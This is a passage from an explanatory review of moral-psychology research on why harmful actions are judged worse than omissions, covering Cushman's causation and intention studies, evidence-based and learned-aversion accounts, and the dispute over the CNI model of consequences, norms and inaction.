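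The role of contact is less certain. Feltz and May describe it as a moderator, a factor that changes the strength of another effect. On a sceptical reading, which they attribute to Greene, means and contact matter only as parts of a typical act of violence, which sets off a mental alarm. On a less sceptical reading, contact only helps people notice that the agent is using someone, just as opening your eyes helps you see that an object is red but isn't part of what makes it red. The distinction might also matter greatly to some people and not at all to others. For example, the average effect would be 0.5 if half the population had an effect of 1 and the other half had an effect of 0.

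But the numbers in the table can be explained without an interaction. In the studies with contact, the agent touched the victim in one version but not the other, so the larger effect could be the sum of separate effects of contact and intention, as in the step from Dennis to Evan to Frank. Testing for an interaction requires varying contact in both the means and the side-effect versions. Greene and colleagues reported in 2009 that personal force and intention did interact. In Cushman and colleagues' burning stories, which have contact pairs for both kinds of harm, the pattern was slightly reversed, with contact lowering the ratings by 0.24 points when the harm was intended and by 0.37 when it was only foreseen.

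People can object strongly to using someone even without touching him, as a case devised by the philosopher Peter Railton shows. A trolley is heading for five workers, and you can beckon to a large man across the track, who will step forward and stop it with his body. In a companion case, you wave the five workers off the track, but another man misreads the wave and steps in front of the trolley. Railton found that people endorsed waving but not beckoning. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, identified a confound that had probably influenced his results, then repeated and extended the study with larger and more diverse samples. They found that people's judgements were influenced both by personal force and by whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

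The intention principle may also apply more readily to some harms than to others. Feltz and May mention studies in which people objected more to sacrificing one piece of property as a means of saving five than to losing it as a side effect, so the distinction does not depend on violence. Doctors and lawyers invoke double effect most often when discussing euthanasia, yet in a series of experiments on euthanasia, Feltz found that whether the death was a means or a foreseen side effect made no difference. People cared mainly about whether the patient had asked to die.

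## Why harmful actions are judged worse: cause, intention and learned aversion, from 2008

By 2007 researchers knew a good deal about which features of a story make people judge harm more severely, but much less about why those features matter. Mikhail thought that people apply moral rules about means and side effects, whether or not they can state them. From 2008 psychologists developed alternative explanations. People might see actions as causing harm more than omissions do, or as more clearly intended. They might judge wrongs less severely when they are hard to prove. Or they might have learned an aversion to certain kinds of action, whatever the consequences in a particular case.

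### Two drunk drivers

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compares Hal and Peter, who both drive home drunk from the same bar and skid. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. The two men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet it doesn't seem right to give them the same sentence.

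To find out what each kind of judgement depends on, Cushman wrote stories that varied three things independently. In one, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, she either believes the heat will reach it or doesn't, and her partner either suffers a burn or lets go in time. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was in stories like this, how permissible it was, how much blame it deserved or how much punishment it deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in the stories' average ratings each factor explained.

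| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The exact percentages depend on how strongly the stories varied each factor, so a death might have counted for more than a burn. The contrast between the rows is more reliable, because all four groups read the same stories.

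In another experiment, Cushman changed the endings in which Jenny does no harm so that her partner lets go of the first piece of metal but then picks up a different hot piece and gets burned anyway. Whether Jenny caused the burn now explained 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness. People also blamed a would-be attacker less when the victim was harmed in some other way than when the victim escaped unhurt.

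That result would be odd if people simply added the damage to the malice. Cushman proposes that they make two assessments. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the person believed and wanted. If nobody gets hurt, people make only the second assessment, and Jenny's malice counts fully. If other metal burns her partner, they also make the first, trace the harm to a different cause, and judge Jenny less harshly.

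The effects of harm and intention on blame may not be entirely separate. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that people also use an outcome to infer what the person was thinking, so part of the effect of harm on blame could come from inferred intentions.

Everyone in Cushman's stories acts, so the results are not direct evidence about omissions. But they suggest a way to test whether people excuse omissions because omissions seem to cause less. If so, the act–omission asymmetry should be larger for judgements of punishment than for judgements of wrongness.

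### The climber and the rock

Many of the students in Spranca and colleagues' first experiment justified their ratings by saying that John caused less when he kept quiet. But condemning someone can also change how much people think he caused. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

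Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, avoided this problem by removing the wrongdoing. They adapted the 2006 scenarios that had tested the action, intention and contact principles. In one pair, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff road. Jack is making the same trip, also with a cord hanging from his car, and passes a climber who is already slipping and could grab the cord if Jack slowed down. In the harmless versions, both men are late for the theatre and a rock replaces the climber.

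Twenty people rated the original stories and twenty rated the harmless ones, using seven-point scales. The table shows how much more they thought the person had caused, or intended, the outcome in the first case of each pair than in the second.

| Comparison | Cause, harm to people | Cause, harmless | Intention, harm to people | Intention, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action against omission | 1.93 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
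| Means against side effect | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Contact against no contact | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

People thought Ed did much more to cause the rock's fall than Jack did, although they saw nothing wrong in either man's behaviour, so condemnation cannot explain the difference. They also thought that people intend means more than side effects, but not that people cause means more. Contact made no reliable difference in the harmless stories, so its apparent effects on cause and intention in the original stories probably came from moral judgement. Cushman and Young suggest that an emotional reaction to physical violence explains the contact principle instead.

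Forty people is a small sample, but causal ratings differed between actions and omissions in all six pairs. The reason for the difference is less clear. Jack's rock would have fallen even if he had never driven past, while Ed's would have stayed where it was. Spranca and colleagues had found that whether the outcome would have happened without the person mattered to people more consistently than any other feature they tested. The ratings may reflect this more than the fact that Jack did nothing.

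Cushman and Young then ran the test that the 2008 results had suggested. The average gap between actions and omissions was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness, and it was larger for punishment in all six pairs. The comparisons for means and contact did not differ reliably between punishment and wrongness. A causal explanation predicts this pattern, although people may also have been thinking of American law, which rarely punishes omissions.

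But the gap for wrongness was still almost three-quarters as large as the gap for punishment. In Cushman's earlier experiments, wrongness had hardly depended on causation. If the same holds here, most of the asymmetry in wrongness must come from something other than causation. Intention could explain part of it, since people also thought Ed intended the rock's fall more than Jack did.

In a third experiment, 500 people judged crimes such as one in which an escaping burglar either knocks a barrel towards a bystander or fails to stop it falling. In ordinary cases, they rated the action 0.17 points more wrong than the omission. The difference was 0.32 in accidents, where he causes harm without intending it. But in failed attempts, where he intends harm and causes none, they rated the omission 0.29 points more wrong. The pattern was the opposite for means and side effects. People rated harm used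 as a means 0.67 points more wrong than harm as a side effect in attempts, but 0.39 points less wrong in accidents.

Cushman and Young conclude that the action principle depends on seeing a cause and the intention principle on seeing an intention. The direction of the results supports them. However, their theory predicts that the differences should disappear when the cause or the intention is missing. Instead, the differences reversed, and the reversals were larger than the ordinary effects the theory was meant to explain.

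Evidence also suggests that people read intentions into actions from a very early age. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene describe a study in which infants of six to seven months watched a hand choose between objects. When the hand always reached for a ball, the infants expected it to keep doing so. When it never reached for the ball, they formed no expectation, although the pattern was equally consistent.

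If people's intuitions come from general ideas about cause and intention, their explicit principles may come later. Cushman and Greene report a test in which about 280 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged a switch case and a pushing case in varying order. Those who judged the switch case first were about 30% more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect afterwards than those who judged it second. The order affected specialists in ethics just as much.

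### Why actions seem to cause more

People tend to see an action as more of a cause than an inaction with the same result, which is called the action effect. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) explains this by how easily people imagine the alternative, much as Kahneman and Miller had explained regret.

Suppose an alarm sounds only if Ann presses a button and Ben leaves a switch alone. People can easily imagine Ann not pressing the button, which would have prevented the alarm, so she seems to have caused it. Ben could have prevented it just as easily by flipping the switch, but people think of that less readily.

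Now suppose that the alarm sounds if *either* Ann presses the button or Ben leaves the switch alone, and both happen. Imagining that Ann didn't press now makes her action seem less causal, because the alarm would have sounded anyway. Ben's inaction was just as redundant, but people are less likely to notice that. The theory therefore predicts that they will see the inaction as more causal. Henne and colleagues found this reversal, which strongly supports the theory because an explanation based on physical force or movement gives no reason to expect it.

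The experiments tested judgments of causation, though, and a reversal in those need not reverse blame. Moral rules can also affect which causes people pick out, as Knobe and Fraser argued in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). If two people take the last pens from a cup and only one of them was allowed to, people see the one who broke the rule as more of a cause of the shortage. Since most social rules forbid actions, actions break rules more often than omissions do, which may often make them seem more causal. The falling rock shows that the effect doesn't require a broken rule, but rule-breaking could still enlarge it in moral cases.

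Spranca and colleagues had preferred to ask only whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. Cushman and Greene use an example to show how broad this test is. Frank wins a shooting competition, so Bruce doesn't get the prize money and cancels his trip home for Thanksgiving. Bruce's aunt then chokes on a cranberry, and he isn't there to save her. She would be alive if Frank had missed, but nobody would hold Frank responsible. Spranca and colleagues could reply that Frank had no way of knowing, whereas John knew about the cayenne pepper. The example shows that people mean more by "cause" than this test captures, but not that they should give the extra part moral weight.

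### When people punish both

Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, studied people who had to pay to punish. In their game, pressing a red button earned a player 40 units of money and took 120 from a victim. Other players could then press a green button to restore the victim's money, at a cost of 40. Pressing red left the group 80 units poorer, and so did refusing to press green. If the victim lost the money, a bystander could propose fines, which the victim could accept or reject. The bystander and the victim shared the cost of imposing them.

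Handfield and colleagues suspected that people punish actions because it is efficient. If there is litter on a beach, usually one person dropped it and many failed to pick it up, so a rule against dropping litter takes fewer punishments to enforce than a rule requiring people to pick it up. The researchers therefore varied how many people had to act, and how many had to refuse to act, for the harm to occur. In one version, two people had to press red and one had to refuse to press green. In the other, one had to press red and two had to refuse to press green.

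Most groups punished actions more than omissions in both versions, 32 of 37 with two actors and 27 of 35 with two omitters. Efficiency made a smaller difference. Still, 86 of the 110 people who proposed any punishment proposed fining an omitter at least once.

After the game, 51% said it was fairer to punish the action, 30% thought both punishments equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. People who saw no difference in fairness punished actions and omissions almost equally. The researchers estimated that they would spend 0.6 units more on punishing an action than an omission, compared with 2.6 units for people with the most one-sided view.

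This suggests that the asymmetry depends on people's rules about who deserves punishment. But people may have adjusted their views on fairness to match what they had just done. Even if the views came first, we would still need to explain why half of the players thought it fairer to punish the action. The two behaviours also differed in more than action and omission, because the red player took money from someone else while the green player only declined to spend some.

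A second study asked 138 people directly about causation. They agreed more strongly that pressing red was a cause of the loss (5.3 out of 7) than that not pressing green was (4.4). All 23 groups punished actions more than omissions. Handfield and colleagues found no link between these causal ratings and punishment, but 23 groups were too few to rule one out.

### Omissions as a way to avoid blame

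In *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011), DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban gave a different reason for leniency towards omissions. Accusing someone is risky unless other people back the accusation, and omissions usually leave little evidence. Someone who watches a stranger drown can say that he panicked or didn't see, but someone who held the stranger's head under water would find it harder to explain himself.

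To test this, they wrote scenarios in which an omission leaves evidence. The wrongdoer presses a button to opt out of rescuing the victim, but the button plainly has no effect on what happens. People judged these wrongdoers as harshly as those who directly caused a death.

A purely causal account has trouble explaining that, because the button caused nothing. But evidence isn't the only possible explanation. Pressing the button also shows that the person made up his mind, so he might seem to intend the death more than someone who just stands there. And pressing it is still an action, even though it is an omission as far as the victim is concerned.

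The asymmetry also appears in non-violent offences. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, had 151 students rate pairs of stories about offences such as theft, littering, flag-burning and paying for sex. In one pair, a man either pays a masseuse for oral sex or gives her a tip and then doesn't stop her when she begins. The students rated the omission as less wrong for 11 of the 12 offences, and the difference for the other, marijuana use, was weaker but in the same direction. An explanation based only on causing harm is too narrow to account for this, though people could also see someone as causing or intending a breach of a rule. The researchers deliberately left out what the characters were thinking, so students may have assumed that the man who didn't stop the masseuse was less keen than the one who paid her for sex.

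If people condemn omissions less, wrongdoers have a reason to choose them. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban tested this with a game in which one player could take money from another player's dollar. The taker had 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents and 90 cents. If time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so waiting left both players worse off than if the taker had chosen 90 cents.

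When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the time run out. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents, 51% did. In a second experiment, which added the option of an equal split, the possibility of punishment raised the figure from 21% to 49%. In the first experiment, third players punished waiting less than taking 90 cents, deducting an average of 14 cents compared with 21. When takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by choosing it, third players punished it more than taking 90 cents.

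DeScioli and his co-authors conclude that choosing an omission is a strategy, not a bias. In the first experiment, however, the strategy earned takers only 1.4 cents more on average. After the average deduction, they kept 70.6 cents (85 − 14.4) by waiting and 69.2 cents (90 − 20.8) by choosing 90. On average, participants had expected deductions of 21 cents for waiting and 23 for taking 90, which would have left a taker who waited with 64 cents instead of 67. Takers who waited may have been more optimistic than the average participant, or they may have wanted to avoid condemnation for its own sake.

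Baron replied on his blog in *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011). He argued that a player who lets the time run out might be confused or distracted, so the takers may have been hiding their intentions, which is different from preferring omissions as such. He also noted that people show omission bias in decisions about vaccination, where failing to vaccinate is more likely to bring punishment than vaccinating. Even if strategy explained everything the takers did, it would not explain why the third players were more lenient. DeScioli's work on evidence offers a reason for that leniency, but people in vignette studies know exactly what the character intended, so the theory holds only if they carry over a habit from situations where proof is harder to get.

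### Emotion and reasoning

Greene's dual-process theory attributes the conflict in trolley cases to two kinds of thinking. People have a fast, automatic response against pushing the man off the footbridge, but they also reason, more slowly and with more effort, that five lives are worth more than one. Flipping the switch triggers a weaker automatic response, so people more often follow their reasoning. On this theory, people should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they are distracted or hurried, and more willing when they have time to think.

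In 2008 Greene and colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of such sacrifices, but not to reject them, when they also had to watch for certain digits. The extra task did not change how often they approved. Many later experiments used time pressure, memory tasks, tiredness or instructions to think carefully. A 2024 meta-analysis of 68 such studies, with 14,003 participants, found that these manipulations changed judgements in the predicted direction by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.12. After a correction for small studies that may have gone unpublished, the estimate was −0.02.

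The theory's supporters could say that many of the manipulations were weak. The estimated effect was 0.11 (interval 0.01 to 0.21) in studies that had checked that their manipulation worked, but only 0.05 for personal dilemmas that divide opinion, which Greene considers the best test. The experiments rule out a large effect of this kind on people's verdicts, but not every version of the theory.

They also reveal little about omissions in particular. In nearly all these dilemmas, acting causes one death and prevents several, so a change in the answers could reflect people's attitude to acting, to using someone or to numbers of deaths. A brain-imaging study that Cushman and Greene describe compared harmful actions and omissions directly. A part of the prefrontal cortex associated with deliberately applying rules was more active when people judged omissions. The activity was greatest in people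 who condemned omissions. If people were applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been greatest in those who excused them most. The result suggests that people condemn harmful actions automatically and need extra thought to condemn omissions as severely, although activity in one brain region is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking.

### A learned value for pushing

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed a different division, borrowed from research on reinforcement learning, which studies how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. One system values each option by working out its likely outcome. The other stores a value for the action itself, based on what has followed it in the past. Emotion can play a part in both, since people care about outcomes too.

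The stored value, Q, changes a little with each experience. If an action leads to a result worth r, then

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose a child starts with no feelings about pushing people, so Q is 0, and α is 0.5. Each time she pushes someone, the tears and the scolding are worth −80 to her. After three pushes, Q has gone from 0 to −40, then −60, then −70.

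Years later she is standing on the footbridge. If each death counts as −10, the outcome of pushing the man is worth −10 and the outcome of doing nothing is worth −50. Suppose she gives a weight w to these outcome values, V, and the rest to the learned values:

score = wV + (1 − w)Q

With w = 0.5, the scores are as follows:

| Option | Outcome value, V | Learned value, Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
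| Push the man | −10 | −70 | −40 |
| Do nothing | −50 | 0 | −25 |
| Throw a switch instead, if there is one | −10 | 0 | −5 |

She refuses to push, although she knows that pushing would save four more lives. She would throw a switch with the same result, because she has had no bad experiences with switches. The value she has learned for pushing contains no information about the trolley. She would push only if w were above 70/110, or about 0.64. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can fully understand the consequences and still reject the better outcome.

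Crockett adds a third, "Pavlovian" system of reflexes, such as holding back when something bad seems likely. She suggests this system could also make people stop thinking a plan through at a painful step, before they consider the benefit.

A 2012 experiment by Cushman, Kurt Gray and others provides evidence that people dislike certain actions apart from their outcomes. Participants acted out violence that they knew was harmless, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or made similar movements without the pretend violence. Expected outcomes don't easily explain this, since everyone knew that nobody would get hurt. But a bodily reaction to pretend violence is quite different from a judgement that a real act is wrong.

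The theory explains the contact principle well, which Cushman and Young's study had left unexplained. It explains the action principle less well. In the boxcar scenarios, people judged Evan more harshly for pulling a lever than Jeff for not pulling one, but few people have had a bad experience with a lever that could have taught them to avoid pulling one. Perhaps they have learned to avoid the broader category of hurting someone. In that case, they must first decide which behaviour counts as hurting someone, and they may do so based on what caused the harm and what the person intended. To explain judgements of other people, the theory must also assume that we imagine doing what they did.

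### Where the predictions differ

Many of these accounts can be true together because they answer different questions. Ideas about cause and intention affect how people understand a story. Learned values affect how they feel about doing something themselves. The need for evidence may explain why societies developed lenient rules about omissions. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) describes moral judgement as sensitive to mental states, actions and consequences, which is compatible with several mechanisms operating at once.

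These explanations conflict when someone offers one of them as the whole explanation. If only causation matters, pressing a button that does nothing should not make an omission seem worse, yet it does. If only evidence matters, the asymmetry should disappear when everyone can see who did what. Everyone could see this in Handfield and colleagues' game, yet most groups still punished people more for pressing red. Learned aversion to particular movements predicts a large difference between pushing someone and pulling a lever, but hardly any between pulling a lever and leaving it alone. In the boxcar scenarios, the second difference was about two-thirds as large as the first, so the theory explains the first but not the second.

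Cases with two sufficient causes could further distinguish the accounts. Suppose a patient dies because one nurse gives him a lethal drug and another withholds treatment for a separate condition, when either act alone would have killed him. If blame follows judged causation as Henne and colleagues describe it, people should judge the nurse who withheld treatment at least as harshly as the one who gave the drug. If the theory of learned aversion is right, they should still judge the nurse who gave the drug more harshly, because giving someone poison feels worse even if the person would have died anyway.

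## Separating consequences, norms and inaction: the CNI model and its critics, from 2013

Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may be following a norm against killing. But someone who hardly cares how many people die would also refuse, as would someone who prefers not to intervene whatever is at stake. Standard dilemmas cannot separate these reasons, because the act that saves more lives is always the one the norm forbids. From 2013 the social psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues tried to separate them by writing new versions of each dilemma and fitting a statistical model to the answers.

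### From two versions to four

Gawronski and Paul Conway began with process dissociation, a method that psychologists had already used in research on memory. They paired each standard dilemma with a version in which the forbidden act would do more harm than good. People guided by consequences should accept the act only in the standard version, while people guided by the norm should reject it in both. Let U be the probability that consequences decide an answer, and D the probability that the norm decides it when consequences don't. Then

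P(accept the act, better outcome) = U + (1 − U)(1 − D)

P(accept the act, worse outcome) = (1 − U)(1 − D)

Suppose people accept the act 46.8% of the time when it has the better outcome and 16.8% of the time when it has the worse one. The difference, U, is 0.3. Since 0.168 = 0.7 × (1 − D), D is 0.76. Because the norm forbids acting in both versions, this high D could reflect a strong attachment to the norm or simply a dislike of acting.

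Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, dealt with this by adding two versions in which a norm requires action. They called the result the CNI model, after consequences, norms and inaction. In one of their dilemmas, you are a surgeon with five badly hurt patients who need organs and another patient who is in a coma and will probably never wake. The table shows the four versions and the percentage of people in the first study who found the act acceptable, as reported in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020).

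| | Acting has the better outcome | Acting has the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act | You could end the man's life support and take his organs, and the five will die if you don't: 26% | The same, but without the organs the five will only have serious health problems: 20% |
| Norm requires the act | A colleague plans to take the organs to spare the five health problems, and you could stop him by telling the director: 78% | The same, but the five will die if you stop him: 67% |

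The model represents each answer as the end of a path through a tree. With probability C, the person answers according to the consequences. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I.

To find how often people will act, add up the paths that end in action. When the norm forbids an act with a better outcome, two paths do. Either consequences decide, or neither consequences nor the norm decides and the person happens to favour action. The same reasoning gives all four equations:

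- forbidden, better outcome: P(action) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- forbidden, worse outcome: P(action) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- required, better outcome: P(action) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- required, worse outcome: P(action) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6, the last term is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168, and (1 − C)N is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The predicted probability of accepting the forbidden act is then 0.468 when its outcome is better and 0.168 when it is worse. For the required act, the probabilities are 0.748 and 0.448.

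The two figures for the forbidden act are the same as in the process dissociation example, where D was 0.76. In the full model, the norm determines the response with probability 0.4, and when it doesn't, a preference for inaction does so with probability 0.6. Together these give the same D, since 0.4 + (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.76.

The model has three unknowns and is fitted to four proportions, so it makes one testable prediction. It predicts that improving the outcome raises acceptance of the act by the same amount, C, whether the norm forbids the act or requires it.

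### What the eight studies found

Each of the eight studies in the 2017 article had between 184 and 201 participants, who judged six dilemmas in all four versions. Two studies compared men with women, two compared people with and without an extra mental load, two varied the question, and two compared people with low and high scores for psychopathy. Each cell of the table gives the results of both studies in a pair.

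| Comparison | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men → women | 0.19 → 0.22, 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.33, 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.56, 0.46 → 0.53 |
| Low → high mental load | 0.21 → 0.18, 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.25, 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.47 → 0.52, 0.46 → 0.55 |
| "Is it acceptable?" → "Would you do it?" | 0.20 → 0.25, 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.39 → 0.33, 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.48 → 0.61, 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Low → high psychopathy | 0.25 → 0.20, 0.27 → 0.13 | 0.25 → 0.12, 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.57 → 0.53, 0.59 → 0.53 |

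Women responded more to norms than men and leaned more towards inaction, but they were no less sensitive to consequences. According to Greene's dual-process theory, mental load should lower sensitivity to consequences (C). Load lowered C slightly in both studies, but not by more than chance could explain. Its only reliable effect was a stronger preference for inaction.

In standard dilemmas, people with psychopathic traits more often choose to sacrifice one person to save several, although they are not thought to be devoted to the general good. The psychopathy results help explain why. With the estimates from the last study, the equations predict that people low in psychopathy will accept the forbidden act 46% of the time when it has the better outcome, compared with 54% for people high in psychopathy. When the outcome is worse, the figures are 19% and 41%. People high in psychopathy look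 more utilitarian in the standard dilemma because they object less to the act, even though the outcome affects their choices less.

Gawronski and colleagues later reported that happy people, and people who had just recalled having power over others, made more "utilitarian" choices because they responded less to norms, rather than more to consequences.

When people judged whether an act was acceptable, the inaction parameter (I) stayed fairly close to 0.5, so they had little general preference for inaction. The parameter rose to about 0.6 when they said what they would do themselves.

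### Whether avoiding action is a separate factor

Baron and Goodwin criticized the model in 2020, starting with its three-way division. They argued that a rule against acting is itself deontological, and that anyone who applies "do no harm" to every dilemma will show a bias against action. Even if a dislike of action fully explained why some people refuse a vaccine that saves more children than it kills, Baron and Goodwin would still call those people non-utilitarian and treat the dislike as the reason.

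Gawronski and colleagues agreed with nearly all of this, and pointed out that they had suggested the same interpretation in 2017. But they had two reasons for keeping the I and N parameters separate. Someone who avoids all action and someone who follows norms give opposite answers when a norm requires action, and asking people what they would do themselves lowers N but raises I. They conceded that "sensitivity to norms" was a misleading label for N alone, and that the I parameter might reflect either an aversion to causing harm or a habit with no moral content.

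In their 2021 reply, Baron and Goodwin accepted that one could reasonably reserve "deontological" for moral rules. Whether the preference for inaction is moral would then depend on whether the same people also avoid action in choices with no moral stakes, which Baron and Goodwin said nobody had tested. The remaining disagreement was mostly about words. Both parameters can count as part of the explanation for why people accept worse outcomes, but there is a reason to separate them when studying how people think.

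I is harder to measure reliably than C or N. When Gawronski and colleagues estimated each parameter separately from odd and even trials in a longer set of 48 dilemmas, the reliability was 0.65 for C and 0.67 for N, but only 0.35 for I. Baron and Goodwin found that people's tendency to act in one of the four versions hardly predicted their tendency to act in the others.

### A weaker duty to stop someone else

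For versions in which a norm requires action, the researchers usually had someone else plan the forbidden act and asked whether you should stop it. Baron and Goodwin objected that the duty to stop a surgeon from killing a patient is weaker than the duty not to kill one yourself. Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties implies the same. Stopping a colleague also has its own consequences, since it may humiliate him, provoke retaliation or weaken the lines of authority, and he may know something that you don't.

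Gawronski and colleagues replied that a difference in strength between prohibitions and requirements is not a flaw in the method, because the model is meant to capture it. The researchers only had to hold the immediate result constant, such as the loss of the same life. If people obey prohibitions more readily than requirements, the difference will show up when N is compared with I.

Baron and Goodwin answered with invented numbers. Suppose people accept the forbidden act 50% of the time when it has the better outcome and 10% when it has the worse one, and accept the required act 90% and 50% of the time in the same two cases. The model gives C = 0.40, N = 0.67 and I = 0.50. If the duty is weaker, and acceptance of the required act falls to 70% and 30%, the model still fits perfectly. C stays the same, but N falls to 0.33 and I rises to 0.75.

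Gawronski and colleagues are therefore right that a weaker duty affects I, but it also halves N, even though people may care about the prohibition as much as before. This limits what researchers can learn from the model about the act–omission asymmetry. If people hold a stricter norm against killing than in favour of saving, the difference affects both N and I, and neither parameter measures it on its own. An I close to 0.5 therefore does not show that people judge killing and letting die alike.

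### Answers that go against both norm and outcome

In two of the four versions, the norm and the outcome favour the same option, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose the other. Baron and Goodwin called such choices "perverse". In the first study, 29% of answers were to accept an act that was both forbidden and worse, and 32% were to reject an act that was both required and better.

The model needs these answers to estimate I. According to its equations, the first kind occurs with probability (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) and the second with probability (1 − C)(1 − N)I. Together they make up (1 − C)(1 − N), the share of answers that neither consequences nor norms decide. In the first study that share was about 61%, of which the second kind made up 32 percentage points, so I was roughly 32/61, or 0.52. If nobody gave perverse answers, either C or N would have to be 1, and both probabilities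 would be zero whatever the value of I.

Baron and Goodwin suspected that many of these people interpreted the dilemmas differently from the researchers. In one dilemma, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless his government pays a ransom, and the president can veto the payment. The researchers assumed that the norm forbids a veto, but many people believe that one should never pay ransoms. In another, a student's rare infection could spread, and the only medicine that would stop it would kill her. Some people thought of quarantining her instead.

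In each of two experiments, 100 people from a mostly American internet panel chose an option and then said which one had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. These are the perverse answers in the first experiment for the two dilemmas borrowed from the 2017 article, counted in two ways:

| Dilemma and version | By the researchers' classification | By each person's own |
|---|---|---|
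| Ransom, both favour inaction | 26% | 7% |
| Ransom, both favour action | 32% | 4% |
| Virus, both favour inaction | 26% | 7% |
| Virus, both favour action | 40% | 9% |

Baron and Goodwin's own dilemmas, which they had tried to make clearer, mostly produced fewer perverse answers. But the last column exaggerates how well people's choices matched their principles. People classified the options after choosing, and many seem to have adjusted their judgement of the norm or the outcome to fit their choice. In the second experiment, eight dilemmas were meant to set the norm against the outcome, yet people who thought the norm favoured an option also tended to think it had the better outcome.

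Carelessness played a part too. People who answered quickly gave more perverse answers, and in the first experiment only 37% of answers correctly identified the omission, although its description always began with "Do nothing". (Some people objected that doing nothing is also a choice.)

Gawronski and colleagues rejected the test itself. Their model describes how answers change when researchers change the norm, and people can follow a norm without consciously thinking about it. They argued that if participants' answers had not followed the classification, the model would have fitted badly and N would have been close to zero. The model fitted in 21 of 23 published studies, and N was above zero in every group except people selected for high psychopathy.

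They checked the six original dilemmas one by one and found that the ransom dilemma did not work as intended. The norm made no detectable difference in six of the eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They advised researchers to drop this dilemma. Without it, 23 of the 24 comparisons between groups gave the same result as before, so it had not produced the main findings.

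Baron and Goodwin thought the test was too weak, because N can be positive even if a large minority reads a dilemma differently. Baron tried to work out the intended classification of some of the dilemmas by reading them, but gave up.

The good fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model is fitted to averages across dilemmas. In the first study, a better outcome raised acceptance by an average of 22 percentage points when the norm forbade the act and 19 points when it required the act, close to the equality that the model implies. But the figures were 49 and 24 in a dilemma about torturing a suspect, and 23 and 32 in the ransom dilemma. These departures from equality largely cancelled out over the six dilemmas.

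Baron and Goodwin wrote a dilemma about cancer screening to show what happens when the dilemmas are clear. A health provider can give everyone a test that saves 1,000 lives or give a random half of its members a test that saves 1,100. The norm is equal treatment. Either test can be the existing plan, so switching between them reverses action and inaction without adding a colleague to report. They gave this and a similar vaccine problem to 118 people, and perverse answers largely disappeared. The two versions in which the norm and the consequences conflict were enough to estimate a bias towards action or inaction and the balance between norms and consequences. They could not show whether someone who favours the better outcome cares more about consequences or less about the norm, which the CNI model was supposed to reveal.

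The two sides also disagreed about psychopathy. Baron and Goodwin reanalysed a later study by Dillon Luke and Gawronski and found that perverse answers became much more common as psychopathy scores rose. The highest scorers accepted an act about as often when the norm and the outcome both opposed it as when both favoured it. The usual link between psychopathy and "utilitarian" choices disappeared once Baron and Goodwin adjusted for these answers. These results would fit the model if such people care less about both norms and outcomes, but they would also be expected if such people read the dilemmas differently or less attentively. Gawronski and colleagues had argued that inattention was not the whole explanation, because Luke's study suggested that some psychopathic participants knew society's standards and didn't apply them.

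### Does it matter which comes first?

The tree puts consequences before norms, but nothing in the data supports that order. If norms come first, N is the difference between the required and forbidden versions. In the worked example, N is then 0.448 − 0.168 = 0.28, and C is 0.3/0.72, or about 0.42. With consequences first, the same four proportions give C = 0.3 and N = 0.4.

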